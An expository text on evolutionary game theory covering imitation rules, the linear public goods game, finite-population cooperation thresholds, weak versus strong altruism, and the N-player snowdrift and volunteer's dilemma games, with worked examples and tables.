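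Loginov finds the same effect in a two-player coordination game. One strategy earns 10 against itself and 0 against the other strategy, which always earns 3. The average payoffs are equal when 30% of players use the first strategy, but under copy-if-better the balance point is 50%. At 40%, the first strategy earns 4 on average but still declines, because most of its users have just earned 0. Loginov also identifies an exception in games with only two possible payoffs. Any two unequal payoffs then differ by the same amount, so copy-if-better gives the replicator equation again.

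The linear public goods game is less sensitive to the copying rule. In a very large population, cooperators and defectors face the same distribution of cooperating co-players. Let m be the number of cooperating co-players a cooperator has, minus the number a defector has, in two separately drawn groups. Positive and negative values of m are equally likely, and the cooperator's lead is

(rc/N)m − (c − rc/N).

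The first part favours neither side, and the second always favours the defector because r < N. Defectors therefore have the higher payoff more often, so cooperators decline under copy-if-better, as they do under proportional copying. Similarly, Loginov proves that copy-if-better eliminates any strictly dominated strategy in two-player games. Neither snowdrift strategy dominates the other, so the outcome of that game may depend on the copying rule.

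### The Fermi rule

Many models use a rule that lies between random copying and copy-if-better. The focal player adopts the model's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(model's payoff − focal player's payoff))),

where β ≥ 0 is the intensity of selection. At β = 0, players copy half the time whatever the payoffs. As β grows, they become more likely to copy better-paid models and less likely to copy worse-paid ones, until only the order of payoffs matters. The formula is the Fermi function from statistical physics, with β in the role of an inverse temperature. Traulsen, Pacheco and Nowak (2007), in *Pairwise Comparison and Selection Temperature in Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, trace its use in games to Blume in 1993 and to Szabó and Tőke in 1998.

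If players compare average payoffs, the large-population limit is

dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh[β(f_C − f_D)/2],

as Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006) show in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*. The function tanh has the same sign as its argument and is zero only at zero. Cooperators therefore spread and decline in the same places as under the replicator equation, and the equilibria are the same. Only the speed differs, and for small β even that is the same apart from a constant factor.

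With single payoffs, tanh applies to each comparison before the averaging, and the limit becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × average of tanh[β(u − v)/2].

Since tanh flattens out, large payoff leads count for less than they would under a linear rule. In the snowdrift game, this hurts cooperators when they lead less often than defectors but by larger amounts. With b = 4 and c = 2 in the two-player game, the share of cooperators settles at 0.67 for β = 0.1, 0.59 for β = 1 and 0.50 for β = 10, moving from the replicator result to the copy-if-better result. Under weak selection, the choice between single and average payoffs hardly matters, which fits what Woelfing and Traulsen found for finite populations.

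Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2023), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, measured the effect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players can respond to a partner's previous move. Players used the Fermi rule and compared either expected payoffs or only the payoffs from their last round. When the benefit of cooperation was three times its cost, the cooperation rate was 52% with expected payoffs and 37% with last-round payoffs. When the benefit was ten times the cost, the rates were 98% and 51%. The higher benefit increased cooperation much less with last-round payoffs because, under strong selection, a player who compares single payoffs responds only to which one is larger.

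In the same model, cooperation came close to its level with expected payoffs when players remembered two or three recent payoffs. The result is similar in the two-player snowdrift game with b = 4 and c = 2 if players copy anyone with a higher average payoff over their last few games, each against a new partner. The fraction of cooperators settles at 0.50 if players remember one game, 0.69 if they remember two and 0.65 if they remember three, compared with 0.67 under the replicator equation.

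*How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) uses proportional imitation to justify the replicator equation, but acknowledges that the studies it cites on learning from successful people do not test whether people follow this rule. Fontanari cites problem-solving experiments in which a rule with some noise best described how people copied others. If that noise takes the Fermi form and people compare payoffs from single games, the replicator equation will give the wrong location for the snowdrift equilibrium.

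## The N-player prisoner's dilemma

In the linear public goods game, contributing changes a player's payoff by the same amount whatever the rest of the group does. A player with j cooperating co-players gets rc(j + 1)/N − c if it cooperates and rcj/N if it defects. The gain from switching to cooperation is therefore

d_j = rc/N − c,

which does not depend on j.

The gain from cooperating is the same for every group composition, so averaging over groups leaves it unchanged. Under binomial sampling, f_C − f_D = rc/N − c at every frequency of cooperators. Cooperators die out if r is below N and take over if r is above N. At r = N, the two strategies earn the same on average, and only chance changes their shares. Unlike the two-player snowdrift game, this game has no stable mixture. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (2026) attributes the single sharp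 threshold to the fact that the marginal return does not vary with the number of cooperators.

The replicator equation also gives the speed of the decline. In groups of five with r = 2 and c = 2, defectors earn 1.2 more than cooperators on average. The largest possible payoff difference, Δ, is 4.4, because a defector with four cooperating co-players earns 3.2 and a lone cooperator earns −1.2. The ratio of cooperators to defectors then halves about every 2.5 units of time, and a population goes from 90% cooperators to 10% in about 16 units.

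### Why everybody ends up worse off

In the same groups of five, a player who stops contributing gains 1.2 but lowers the payoff of each of the four co-players by 0.8, so the group's total payoff falls by 2. If all five stop, each player's payoff falls from 2 to 0, even though each gained from its own switch. In a large population, the average payoff is proportional to the share of cooperators, x, and equals (r − 1)cx.

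This conflict exists only if r lies between 1 and N. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) stresses that in this range universal defection gives each player, as well as the group as a whole, a lower payoff than universal cooperation.

The same two limits appear when the game is broken down into pairs. Hamburger's equivalence between the group game and a set of two-player games holds for any N. Let each player play a donation game, the prisoner's dilemma with a benefit and a cost, against each of its N−1 co-players. A cooperator gives each partner rc/N, at a cost to itself of (c − rc/N)/(N−1) per partner. With j cooperating partners, it earns

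j × rc/N − (c − rc/N) = rc(j + 1)/N − c,

exactly as in the group game, and a defector earns rcj/N. In the groups of five, a cooperator gives 0.8 to each partner at a cost of 0.3. The cost is positive only if r is below N, and the benefit exceeds the cost only if r is above 1. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, derive an equivalent two-player payoff matrix, using average payoffs per partner instead of totals, and likewise find a prisoner's dilemma for r between 1 and N.

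Hauert and McAvoy call games that split up in this way additive. They caution that in populations where players can meet only certain others, some members of a group may be unable to interact in pairs.

### The threshold in a finite population

When groups form without replacement, r has to be somewhat larger than N for cooperators to do better. Cooperators have on average (N−1)/(Z−1) fewer cooperating co-players than defectors, and each cooperating co-player is worth rc/N. Subtracting this loss from the gain from switching gives

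f_C − f_D = (rc/N − c) − (rc/N)(N−1)/(Z−1) = (rc/N)(Z−N)/(Z−1) − c.

The number of cooperators, k, again drops out. The difference is positive only if

r > N(Z−1)/(Z−N).

For groups of 5, the threshold is 9 in a population of 10, 5 × 19/15 (or 6.33) in a population of 20, 5.21 in a population of 100 and 5.02 in a population of 1,000. Hauert and McAvoy give the same condition, as do Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*.

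When r is between 5 and 6.33, a player gains by contributing but falls behind the others. Suppose r = 6 and c = 2 in the population of 20. A contributor gets back 2.4 and is 0.4 better off. Each of the other 19 players has a 4/19 chance of being in the contributor's group and receiving 2.4, so each gains 0.51 on average. The contributor ends up about 0.11 behind them, which matters because imitation depends on who earns more. Hauert and McAvoy describe defection in this range as an act of spite, since a defector gives up some payoff and the others lose more.

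Either strategy can reach 100% by chance in a finite population, so it is not obvious what it means for selection to favour one of them. Wang and colleagues let players switch strategy at random, but so rarely that the population nearly always consists entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors. Selection favours cooperation if the population spends more than half its time with all players cooperating. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* gives the ratio of time with all cooperating to time with all defecting as e^(β(Z−1)(f_C − f_D)), under the Fermi rule with average payoffs. In the population of 20, with c = 2 and β = 0.1, all players cooperate 7% of the time at r = 2, 45% at r = 6 and 60% at r = 7.

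### When contributors get nothing back

In some models, contributors receive no share of the benefit they produce. A cooperator loses c and produces a total benefit b, which its N−1 co-players share equally. The gain from switching to cooperation is then −c, so cooperating lowers a player's own payoff whatever the group size or benefit.

Sampling without replacement again leaves cooperators with (N−1)/(Z−1) fewer cooperating co-players, each now worth b/(N−1). The group size cancels, and a cooperator's average disadvantage is

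c + b/(Z−1).

A cooperator's benefit goes to randomly chosen members of the rest of the population, so each of the other Z−1 individuals receives b/(Z−1) on average, however many co-players share it. With c = 2 and b = 4 in a population of 20, a cooperator's disadvantage relative to defectors is 2.21, compared with 1.37 in the ordinary game with r = 2 and groups of five. Raising b to 12 increases the disadvantage to 2.63 because competitors receive more.

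De Silva, Hauert and colleagues (2009), in *Freedom, enforcement, and the social dilemma of strong altruism*, trace this "others-only" variant to experiments by Toshio Yamagishi in 1986. Yamagishi wanted to learn about very large groups, where a player's return from its own contribution is negligible. For practical reasons he had to use small groups, so he removed that return. De Silva and colleagues adopted the rule because earlier models let players opt out, and if few took part, the group could become smaller than r and the dilemma disappeared. One colleague called this a "sleight of hand". The others-only rule keeps the dilemma in groups of every size.

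### Strong and weak altruism

Treating a contributor's own share as a discount on their cost turns the ordinary game into an others-only game. The contributor then pays a net cost of c − rc/N and gives the others a total of rc(N−1)/N. Substituting these amounts for c and b, respectively, in c + b/(Z−1) gives the ordinary game's finite-population disadvantage. Unlike the cost in the others-only game, this net cost becomes negative when r exceeds N.

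Biologists call an act strongly altruistic if it lowers the actor's own payoff, and weakly altruistic if it raises that payoff but raises the payoffs of the other group members by more. *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* (2012) defines weak altruism this way. By this definition, contributing is strong altruism when r is below N and weak altruism when r is above N.

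De Silva and colleagues, however, define weak altruism more broadly, as any case where contributors get something back, even if it is less than they put in. With r = 2 in a group of five, contributing is weak altruism in their sense but strong altruism by the definition based on net cost. The net-cost definition is more useful for prediction because the sign of the net cost determines which strategy spreads in a large, randomly mixed population.

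### Behind in every group, ahead overall

Weak altruism produces another case of Simpson's paradox. Defectors earn c more than cooperators in every mixed group, but when r is above N, cooperators earn more on average in a large population.

Two groups of four play the game with c = 2. Group A has three cooperators and one defector, and group B has one cooperator and three defectors.

| Multiplication factor | Strategy | Payoff in group A | Payoff in group B | Average per player |
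|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 6 | cooperator | 7 | 1 | 5.5 |
| r = 6 | defector | 9 | 3 | 4.5 |
| r = 2 | cooperator | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| r = 2 | defector | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

At r = 6, defectors earn 2 more than cooperators within each group, but cooperators earn 1 more overall because three of the four cooperators are in the group with the larger pot and three of the four defectors are in the other. At r = 2, the difference between the pots is too small to make up for the cost of contributing, so defectors earn more both within each group and overall.

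Cooperators and defectors in the table both have 1.5 cooperating co-players on average, so the groups are not unusually favourable to cooperators. The averages would be the same if groups formed at random in a very large population in which half the players cooperate. Cooperators are in more cooperative groups only because each of them counts towards its own group's total.

Chalub and Souza call a strategy insuperable if nobody in the group can earn more than a player who uses it. Defection in the linear game is insuperable for every r, but it is dominant only when r is below N. Dominance depends on what a player would earn from each strategy with the same co-players, whereas insuperability depends on what different players in the same group earn. Any two of these players have different co-players, because each is a co-player of the other.

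The paradox also appears in the shares of the two types over time. Suppose each unit of payoff at r = 6 produces one offspring. Group A produces 21 cooperators and 9 defectors, so its share of cooperators falls from 75% to 70%. Group B produces 1 cooperator and 9 defectors, so its share falls from 25% to 10%. Overall, the share of cooperators rises from 50% to 55%, because group A has three times as many offspring as group B. *How to measure group selection in real-world populations* (2012) proposes looking for this pattern in nature, and notes that it cannot occur if all groups grow by about the same amount.

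Whether cooperators benefit therefore depends on whom they compete with. In the usual imitation models, players compare themselves with someone from the whole population. *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* points out that this setup is virtually identical to the trait-group model that the biologist David Sloan Wilson proposed in the 1970s, in which individuals earn payoffs in small groups but compete across the population.

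William Hamilton's model from the same period has competition within groups but leads to the same result if reproduction is asexual. A group's number of offspring is proportional to its total payoff, and its members then compete to be the parents. Group A would have 30 offspring. Its cooperators earned 21 of the 30 units, so they would produce 21 of the offspring on average, the same number as if each individual had reproduced in proportion to its own payoff. In both models, weak but not strong altruism can spread through randomly formed groups.

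Strong altruism can evolve under different assumptions about reproduction or how long groups last. Fontanari and Santos (2024), in *Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model*, show that it can evolve in Hamilton's model if every offspring needs two different parents. In a group of two, the defector then loses its advantage within the group because both members must be parents. The conditions are demanding in larger groups. With a baseline fitness of 1 and groups of five, rare cooperators can spread only if c is below 1/7, and at c = 0.05 the factor r must be above about 43. Fletcher and Zwick (2007), in *The Evolution of Altruism*, find that strong altruism can also evolve if groups form at random but last for several generations before they mix again.

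### Is the linear game the right standard?

Many researchers treat the linear game as the basic model of cooperation in groups. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) uses it as a "null model", and *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020) presents it as the paradigmatic social dilemma for groups. *Two-level Fisher-Wright framework with selection and migration* (2011) endorses an earlier description of it as "the mother of all cooperative models". Powers, Penn and Watson (2011) write in *The Concurrent Evolution of Cooperation and the Population Structures that Support it* that most models of social evolution implicitly assume an N-player prisoner's dilemma.

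Archetti and Scheuring object that this gives far too much attention to a special case. Besides enzymes, they cite antibiotic resistance in bacteria and cooperative hunting as cases in which benefits do not rise linearly. They also argue that the shape of the benefit determines which dilemma players face. Assuming linearity for groups is therefore like assuming that every two-player interaction is a prisoner's dilemma. Biologists who make this assumption look for relatedness, repeated meetings or punishment to explain cooperation, when a nonlinear benefit might be enough. Hauert and McAvoy agree that real returns are "almost certainly not linear", and Gokhale and Traulsen report that a growing number of experiments and models cast doubt on how widely the game applies.

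The linear game is a useful baseline despite the strong empirical objection. Its outcome under random grouping depends only on r, N and Z, so if cooperators survive below the threshold in a more complicated model, one or more of the added features must be responsible. Additivity also simplifies the calculation of inclusive fitness, which counts an act's effects on relatives as well as on the actor. *Inclusive Fitness and Game Theory* shows how to transform non-additive games, including the snowdrift game, so that the same decomposition works.

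Wang and colleagues found that the linear game's finite-population condition still holds under weak selection and rare random switching when r varies in any way with the number of contributors. The r in the condition is then the factor for a group in which everyone contributes. They checked this in simulations of 100 players in groups of five. Under one payoff rule, which gave a high return only if all five contributed, cooperators were still the majority in the long-run average once that return passed 5.21. In a large population that starts with few cooperators, however, groups of five contributors would hardly ever form, and selection would work against cooperation.

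A nonlinear benefit does not always change the outcome in a large population. Archetti and Scheuring review a 1991 result by Motro for benefits that rise at a steadily increasing or decreasing rate. If no contribution raises the contributor's own benefit by more than c, defection is the only evolutionarily stable strategy, as in the linear game with r below N. The linear game becomes misleading when contributing raises a player's payoff in some groups but not in others, as in the snowdrift game.

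## The N-player snowdrift game

A player in the snowdrift game gains b − c by cooperating if all its co-players defect. If j ≥ 1 of them cooperate, it loses c/(j + 1), its share of the work, by cooperating too. How often each case arises depends on how common cooperators are, so the population can settle at a mixture of cooperators and defectors, as in the two-player game. To find that mixture, we assume for now that one cooperator is enough to produce the benefit, that all groups have the same size, and that the population is very large.

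### Deriving the equilibrium

A defector gets b unless all N−1 co-players defect too. Its average payoff is therefore

f_D = b[1 − (1 − x)ᴺ⁻¹].

A cooperator always gets b, but its cost depends on how many others help:

f_C = b − c × Σ C(N−1, j) xʲ(1 − x)ᴺ⁻¹⁻ʲ/(j + 1),

where j runs from 0 to N−1. The division by j + 1 looks awkward, but an identity removes it:

C(N−1, j)/(j + 1) = C(N, j+1)/N.

This follows from counting in two ways the choices of j + 1 cooperators out of N players, with one of the cooperators named the focal player. Picking the cooperators first gives (j + 1) × C(N, j+1) choices. Picking the focal player first, and then its j cooperating co-players, gives N × C(N−1, j), which must be the same number.

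With this substitution, each term of the sum becomes the probability that a random group of N contains exactly j + 1 cooperators, divided by Nx. Since j + 1 takes every value from 1 to N, these probabilities add up to the chance that the group has at least one cooperator. The result is

f_C = b − c[1 − (1 − x)ᴺ]/(Nx),

which matches the formula for finite populations, with (1 − x)ᴺ as the chance that a random group has no cooperators.

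Setting f_C equal to f_D and multiplying by Nx/b gives the equilibrium equation:

γ(1 − x)ᴺ + Nx(1 − x)ᴺ⁻¹ − γ = 0.

Zheng and colleagues derived this equation for an evolving population, and Weesie and Franzen gave an equivalent one for rational players who each volunteer with the same probability. The two problems have the same solution because a player can't tell whether its co-players randomise or come from a population of fixed types, and the difference doesn't affect its expected payoff.

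The equation also holds at x = 0, but only because of the multiplication by x. For any other x, it can be rearranged as

γ = Nx(1 − x)ᴺ⁻¹/[1 − (1 − x)ᴺ].

The numerator is the probability that a group has exactly one cooperator, and the denominator is the probability that it has at least one. At equilibrium, γ therefore equals the fraction of successful groups in which one player does all the work. For example, if the cost is half the benefit, one player shovels alone in half of the groups that clear the road.

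This form also shows that there is only one equilibrium mixture. As x rises, groups with two or more cooperators become more common relative to groups with one, so among groups with any cooperators, the fraction with a lone shoveller falls steadily from 1 to 0. It equals each value of γ between 0 and 1 exactly once, at a lower x for a higher γ. Below that x, the fraction is higher than at equilibrium, and cooperators earn more than defectors. A lone shoveller does all the work, but when most shovellers work alone, defectors are often in groups where nobody shovels.

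Groups of three have a fairly simple exact solution:

1 − x* = [γ + √(12γ − 3γ²)]/(6 − 2γ).

At γ = 0.5, x* is 0.442. Zheng and colleagues note that exact solutions exist for groups of up to four players, while larger groups require numerical solutions.

### Why neither pure state is stable

When almost everybody defects, a rare cooperator has only defectors as co-players and earns b − c, while nearly all defectors earn nothing. Cooperators therefore spread as long as c is below b, whatever the group size.

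If almost everybody cooperates, a cooperator earns b − c/N and a rare defector earns b, which is c/N more, so defectors spread. Because both pure states are unstable and x* is the only mixed equilibrium, the population moves to x* from any starting mix of the two types.

The two invasions happen at very different speeds in large groups. Under proportional imitation with Δ = b, rare cooperators initially grow at rate 1 − γ and rare defectors at rate γ/N. At γ = 0.5, rare cooperators double every 1.4 units of time in groups of any size. In pairs, rare defectors take 2.8 units to double. In groups of ten they take 13.9, because each defector saves only a tenth of the cost.

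If c is above b, defection dominates in groups of every size, as it does in pairs, and cooperators die out.

### From pairs to groups of ten

The table gives the equilibrium at γ = 0.5.

| Group size N | Share of cooperators x* | Average cooperators per group | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 1.33 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.261 | 1.30 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.128 | 1.28 | 25% |

In groups of five, each player fails to cooperate with probability 1 − x* = 0.739, so nobody cooperates with probability 0.739⁵, or 22%. Exactly one player cooperates with probability 5 × 0.261 × 0.739⁴, or 39%, and two or more cooperate in the remaining 39% of groups. Half of the groups with any cooperators therefore have only one, as the equilibrium condition requires.

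A group of ten is more than twice as likely as a pair to leave the snowdrift uncleared, even though it has more potential shovellers. The drift stays uncleared only if a given player and all its co-players defect. The chance that all the co-players defect falls only slightly with group size, from 33% in pairs to 30% in groups of five and 29% in groups of ten. But the chance that the given player defects rises from 33% to 74% and then 87%.

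Weesie and Franzen prove that the failure rate rises with group size at every cost ratio below 1. The next table shows how much the failure rate depends on the cost ratio.

| Cost ratio γ | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | Very large N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 4% | 6% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 22% | 25% | 28% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 59% | 62% | 65% |

Failures can become more common in larger groups even when the average number of cooperators per group rises. At γ = 0.2, this average rises from 1.78 in pairs to 2.66 in very large groups, but failures still increase because the number of cooperators varies more from group to group.

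All these comparisons hold b and c fixed as the group grows, as Weesie and Franzen point out for their own results. This assumption suits a snowdrift, which takes the same work to clear however many drivers are waiting, but it suits a common room less well, because more users make more mess. If the total cost grows with the group as 0.5N and the benefit stays at 4 per player, γ equals N/8, and cooperators die out in groups of eight or more.

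### Very large groups

The share of cooperators goes to zero as groups grow, but the average number of cooperators in a group, y = Nx*, does not. With x = y/N, both (1 − x)ᴺ and (1 − x)ᴺ⁻¹ approach e^(−y) for large N. The equilibrium equation becomes γe^(−y) + ye^(−y) − γ = 0, or

γ = y/(e^y − 1).

The number of cooperators in a group then follows a Poisson distribution with mean y, so the probability that nobody cooperates is e^(−y). At γ = 0.5, the condition is e^y = 1 + 2y. Koh, Kumar and Goh (2024), in *Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma*, give the solution as y ≈ 1.256, which means that about 28% of groups have no cooperators.

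The limit is a good approximation even for small groups. Dividing 1.256 by N gives 0.251 for groups of five, where the exact share is 0.261, and 0.126 for groups of ten, where it is 0.128.

Weesie and Franzen gave this limit in 1998, but they described y as falling from 1 to 0 as γ rises from 0 to 1. It actually falls from infinity to 0. At γ = 0.1, for example, y is about 3.6.

Zheng and colleagues gave a different formula for large groups:

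x* = 2(1 − γ)/[(N − 1)(2 − γ)].

At γ = 0.5 and N = 10, the earlier formula gives 0.074, but the correct value is 0.128. Fontanari and Santos derive the limit above in *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* and note that the earlier formula is valid only for γ close to 1.

The error comes from treating x as small. Expanding the equilibrium equation in powers of x and keeping only the first two gives

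Nx(1 − γ) − N(N − 1)x²(1 − γ/2) ≈ 0,

and solving this for x yields the formula of Zheng and colleagues. The next term is of order (Nx)³. It would be negligible if Nx were small, but Nx approaches 1.256 at γ = 0.5, so the omitted terms are as important as the ones that remain. Only when γ is near 1 do groups have so few cooperators that Nx itself is small. There, y is approximately 2(1 − γ).

| Cost ratio γ | Exact x* for N = 10 | Formula of Zheng and colleagues |
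|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.249 | 0.099 |
| 0.5 | 0.128 | 0.074 |
| 0.9 | 0.023 | 0.020 |

The formula is exact for pairs, because the equation then has no higher powers of x to omit. The mistake does not affect Zheng and colleagues' other results. They compared their simulations with solutions of the full equation, and they correctly concluded that x* shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

### When every volunteer pays the full cost

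Comparing the N-player snowdrift game with the volunteer's dilemma shows how much more attractive cooperation becomes when cooperators share the cost. Diekmann (1985) introduced the volunteer's dilemma in *Volunteer's Dilemma* as a model of social traps. In that game, each volunteer bears the full cost c, which fits actions that people cannot divide, such as phoning the police. If three witnesses call, each spends the time that one call takes.

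A volunteer earns b − c whatever the others do. A defector still earns b[1 − (1 − x)ᴺ⁻¹] on average, so the two are equal when

(1 − x)ᴺ⁻¹ = γ.

If a share x of players volunteer, the chance that nobody else in a player's group volunteers is (1 − x)^(N−1). A player gains by volunteering if this chance exceeds the cost-to-benefit ratio γ, and loses if it is lower. At equilibrium the two are equal, so the share of volunteers is x* = 1 − γ^(1/(N−1)), and the probability that nobody volunteers and the group fails is γ^(N/(N−1)).

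At γ = 0.5, the two games compare as follows.

| Group size N | Cooperators, full cost | Cooperators, shared cost | Failures, full cost | Failures, shared cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 25% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.159 | 0.261 | 42% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.074 | 0.128 | 46% | 25% |

The 0.074 in the last row matches the faulty snowdrift estimate only by coincidence.

The chance that all of a player's co-players defect is γ in groups of every size. The whole group fails if the player defects too, and the player becomes almost certain to defect as the group grows, so the failure rate rises towards γ. *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (Archetti, 2009) applies this to animals that spot a predator. If giving the alarm lowers an animal's payoff by 0.3 and an unannounced attack lowers each animal's payoff by 1, the chance that nobody gives the alarm is 9% with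 two animals, 26% with ten and 29% with fifty.

Cost sharing increases the proportion of cooperators at every γ, but at most doubles it. Weesie and Franzen find that the ratio of the proportion with sharing to the proportion without it rises from 1 to 2 as γ goes from 0 to 1. When the cost is very low, almost everyone in a small group volunteers even without sharing. When the cost is close to the benefit, there are few cooperators in either game. Sharing improves the chance of success by at most 20 percentage points in pairs and slightly more in large groups.

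Instead of dividing the cost equally, the volunteers could draw lots to choose one of them to pay all of it. A volunteer with j other volunteers then pays c with probability 1/(j + 1), so its expected cost is the same as under equal division. Average payoffs and the equilibrium under the replicator equation therefore do not change. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, also finds that the failure rate rises with group size when only one volunteer has to act. Weesie and Franzen show that players who dislike risk volunteer less often under a lottery than under equal division.

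The failure rate need not rise with group size if costs fall faster than under equal sharing. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* uses a cost that falls exponentially. If the initial cost is low enough, larger groups may succeed more often, even though each member is less likely to volunteer. The paper suggests that this could describe some political and military conflicts. Extra volunteers in such a case reduce the total cost, rather than only spreading it as they do in the snowdrift game.

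### What the population loses

The average payoff in the snowdrift game takes only a few steps to work out, and Koh and colleagues give a short proof. If at least one player cooperates, the group's members receive Nb between them and pay c, however many of them share the work. That comes to b − c/N per player. If nobody cooperates, everybody gets nothing. The population's average payoff is therefore

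(b − c/N)[1 − (1 − x)ᴺ].

This rises with x, from 0 when everybody defects to b − c/N when everybody cooperates. At equilibrium, the population loses a fraction of the full-cooperation payoff that equals the chance that nobody in a group cooperates. With b = 4 and c = 2, the amounts are as follows.

| Group size N | Average payoff at x* | Payoff under full cooperation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.67 | 3.00 | 0.33 |
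| 5 | 2.80 | 3.60 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 2.84 | 3.80 | 0.96 |
| very large | 2.86 | 4.00 | 1.14 |

Larger groups fail more often, but their members earn slightly more on average. At equilibrium, cooperators and defectors have the same average earnings, and a defector's earnings depend on how many of its co-players cooperate. That number averages 0.67 in pairs, 1.04 in groups of five and 1.15 in groups of ten, so a defector in a larger group is less likely to be stranded. The overall failure rate still rises because cooperators, who always get home, make up a smaller share of the players.

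How well a group does depends on whether one counts successes or payoffs. Archetti concludes from the failure rate in the volunteer's dilemma that adding members does not benefit the group. Battaglini and Palfrey (2025), in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, look at payoffs in a version where each player has its own cost of volunteering, known only to that player. The chance of success may fall as the group grows, but the average payoff never does. In a very large group, every member can expect about the same payoff as a member with the lowest possible cost.

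If all players have the same cost and each volunteer bears it in full, the average payoff at equilibrium does not depend on group size. Volunteers earn b − c for certain, so at equilibrium defectors average b − c as well. With b = 4 and c = 2, that is 2. Diekmann notes that this is no more than a player could guarantee by volunteering. Weesie and Franzen cite John Harsanyi's argument that rational players should therefore volunteer, since taking a risk at equilibrium does not raise their average payoff. The argument does not apply to the snowdrift game, where a player who shovels is also sure of at least 2 but the equilibrium payoff is between 2.67 and 2.86.

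The volunteer's dilemma wastes resources when a group has no volunteers and misses the benefit, and when a group has several and each bears the full cost. A population of volunteers would therefore earn b − c, the same as the mixed population. In the snowdrift game, extra cooperators waste nothing, so the only loss comes from groups in which nobody cooperates.

That loss persists because a player who switches to cooperation receives only part of the gain. In the snowdrift equilibrium for groups of five, a player's four co-players all defect 30% of the time. Switching from defection to cooperation then raises the group's total payoff from 0 to 18. In all other cases the total stays the same, because the player takes over some of the cost from those already cooperating. The group's expected gain is 5.4, but the player gains nothing on average, since both strategies have the same expected payoff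 at equilibrium. The co-players receive all of the 5.4, or about 1.35 each.

In the linear public goods game with r below N, the population earns none of what it could have earned by cooperating. In groups of five, the snowdrift population earns 78% of what it would under full cooperation at γ = 0.5, but only 41% at γ = 0.8. The snowdrift game's advantage over the prisoner's dilemma is therefore much smaller when the job costs nearly as much as it is worth to each player.

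Full cooperation is also unnecessary in the snowdrift game. *On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing* (2026) notes that any non-zero number of volunteers is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. A group in which the same player always shovels earns as much in total as one in which everybody does. Having a fixed lone volunteer is also a Nash equilibrium, and Koh and colleagues show that the game has exactly N equilibria in which no player randomises, one for each possible lone volunteer.

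Players who could make binding agreements would do better to draw lots among the whole group. Each would then earn b − c/N on average, which is 3.6 in groups of five, compared with 2.80 at the mixed equilibrium. Weesie and Franzen point out that rational players would prefer this to a lottery among volunteers, which fails if nobody volunteers. Archetti describes a similar arrangement in Florida scrub jays, which live in family groups and take turns watching for predators, with little overlap between shifts. Members of a stable family can learn whose turn it is, unlike strangers in a newly drawn group.

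## Reading the outcome from the gains from switching

The snowdrift equilibrium was fairly easy to work out because an identity removed the division by j + 1. Other payoff rules need other tricks, and for groups of more than five there is usually no formula for the equilibrium. Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, showed that the signs of N numbers can often tell us whether cooperators die out, take over or coexist with defectors, without solving for the equilibrium.

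### From a list of gains to an average

The numbers are the gains from switching. For each possible number j of cooperating co-players, d_j is what a player gains by cooperating instead of defecting. A group of N therefore has a list of N gains, from d_0, when nobody else cooperates, to d_(N−1), when everybody else does. In groups of five with c = 2, the lists for the two main games are

- −1.2, −1.2, −1.2, −1.2, −1.2 in the linear public goods game with r = 2;
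- 2, −1, −0.67, −0.5, −0.4 in the snowdrift game with b = 4.

Under binomial sampling, the average advantage of cooperators over defectors is

f_C − f_D = Σ C(N−1, j) xʲ(1 − x)ᴺ⁻¹⁻ʲ d_j,

where j runs from 0 to N−1. This is a Bernstein polynomial with the gains as its coefficients. Sergei Bernstein introduced such polynomials in 1912 to prove a theorem about approximating curves, and designers now use them to draw curves by computer, because the curve keeps much of the shape of its list of coefficients.

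The average advantage equals d_0 at x = 0 and d_(N−1) at x = 1. The first gain therefore determines whether rare cooperators spread, and the last gain determines whether a population of cooperators can resist rare defectors. If either gain is zero, the nearest non-zero gain in the list determines the result instead.

The list also limits how many mixtures there can be at which both strategies earn the same. Count how often the sign changes from one gain to the next, ignoring zeros. The number of such mixtures is equal to the number of sign changes or smaller by an even number. (A mixture at which the curve touches zero without crossing it counts twice.)

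This follows from a rule that Descartes found for ordinary polynomials. Dividing the average advantage by (1 − x)ᴺ⁻¹ and writing z for x/(1 − x), the ratio of cooperators to defectors, gives

Σ C(N−1, j) d_j zʲ.

The coefficients of this polynomial have the same signs as the gains, so by Descartes' rule of signs, the number of positive roots equals the number of sign changes in the sequence of gains, or is smaller by an even number.

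As cooperators become more common, the weight in the average moves from the start of the list towards the end. A run of positive gains in the middle may be too short, or its gains too small, to make the average positive. The average then has two fewer sign changes than the list, which changes sign at the start and end of the run, so the two counts differ by an even number.

### No, one or two changes of sign

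For lists with up to two sign changes, Peña and colleagues give a complete classification.

| Signs of the gains, in order | Where the population settles |
|---|---|
| all − | everybody defects |
| all + | everybody cooperates |
| +, then − | a stable mixture |
| −, then + | everybody defects or everybody cooperates, depending on the start |
| −, then +, then − | everybody defects, or possibly a stable mixture, depending on the start |
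| +, then −, then + | everybody cooperates, or possibly a stable mixture, depending on the start |

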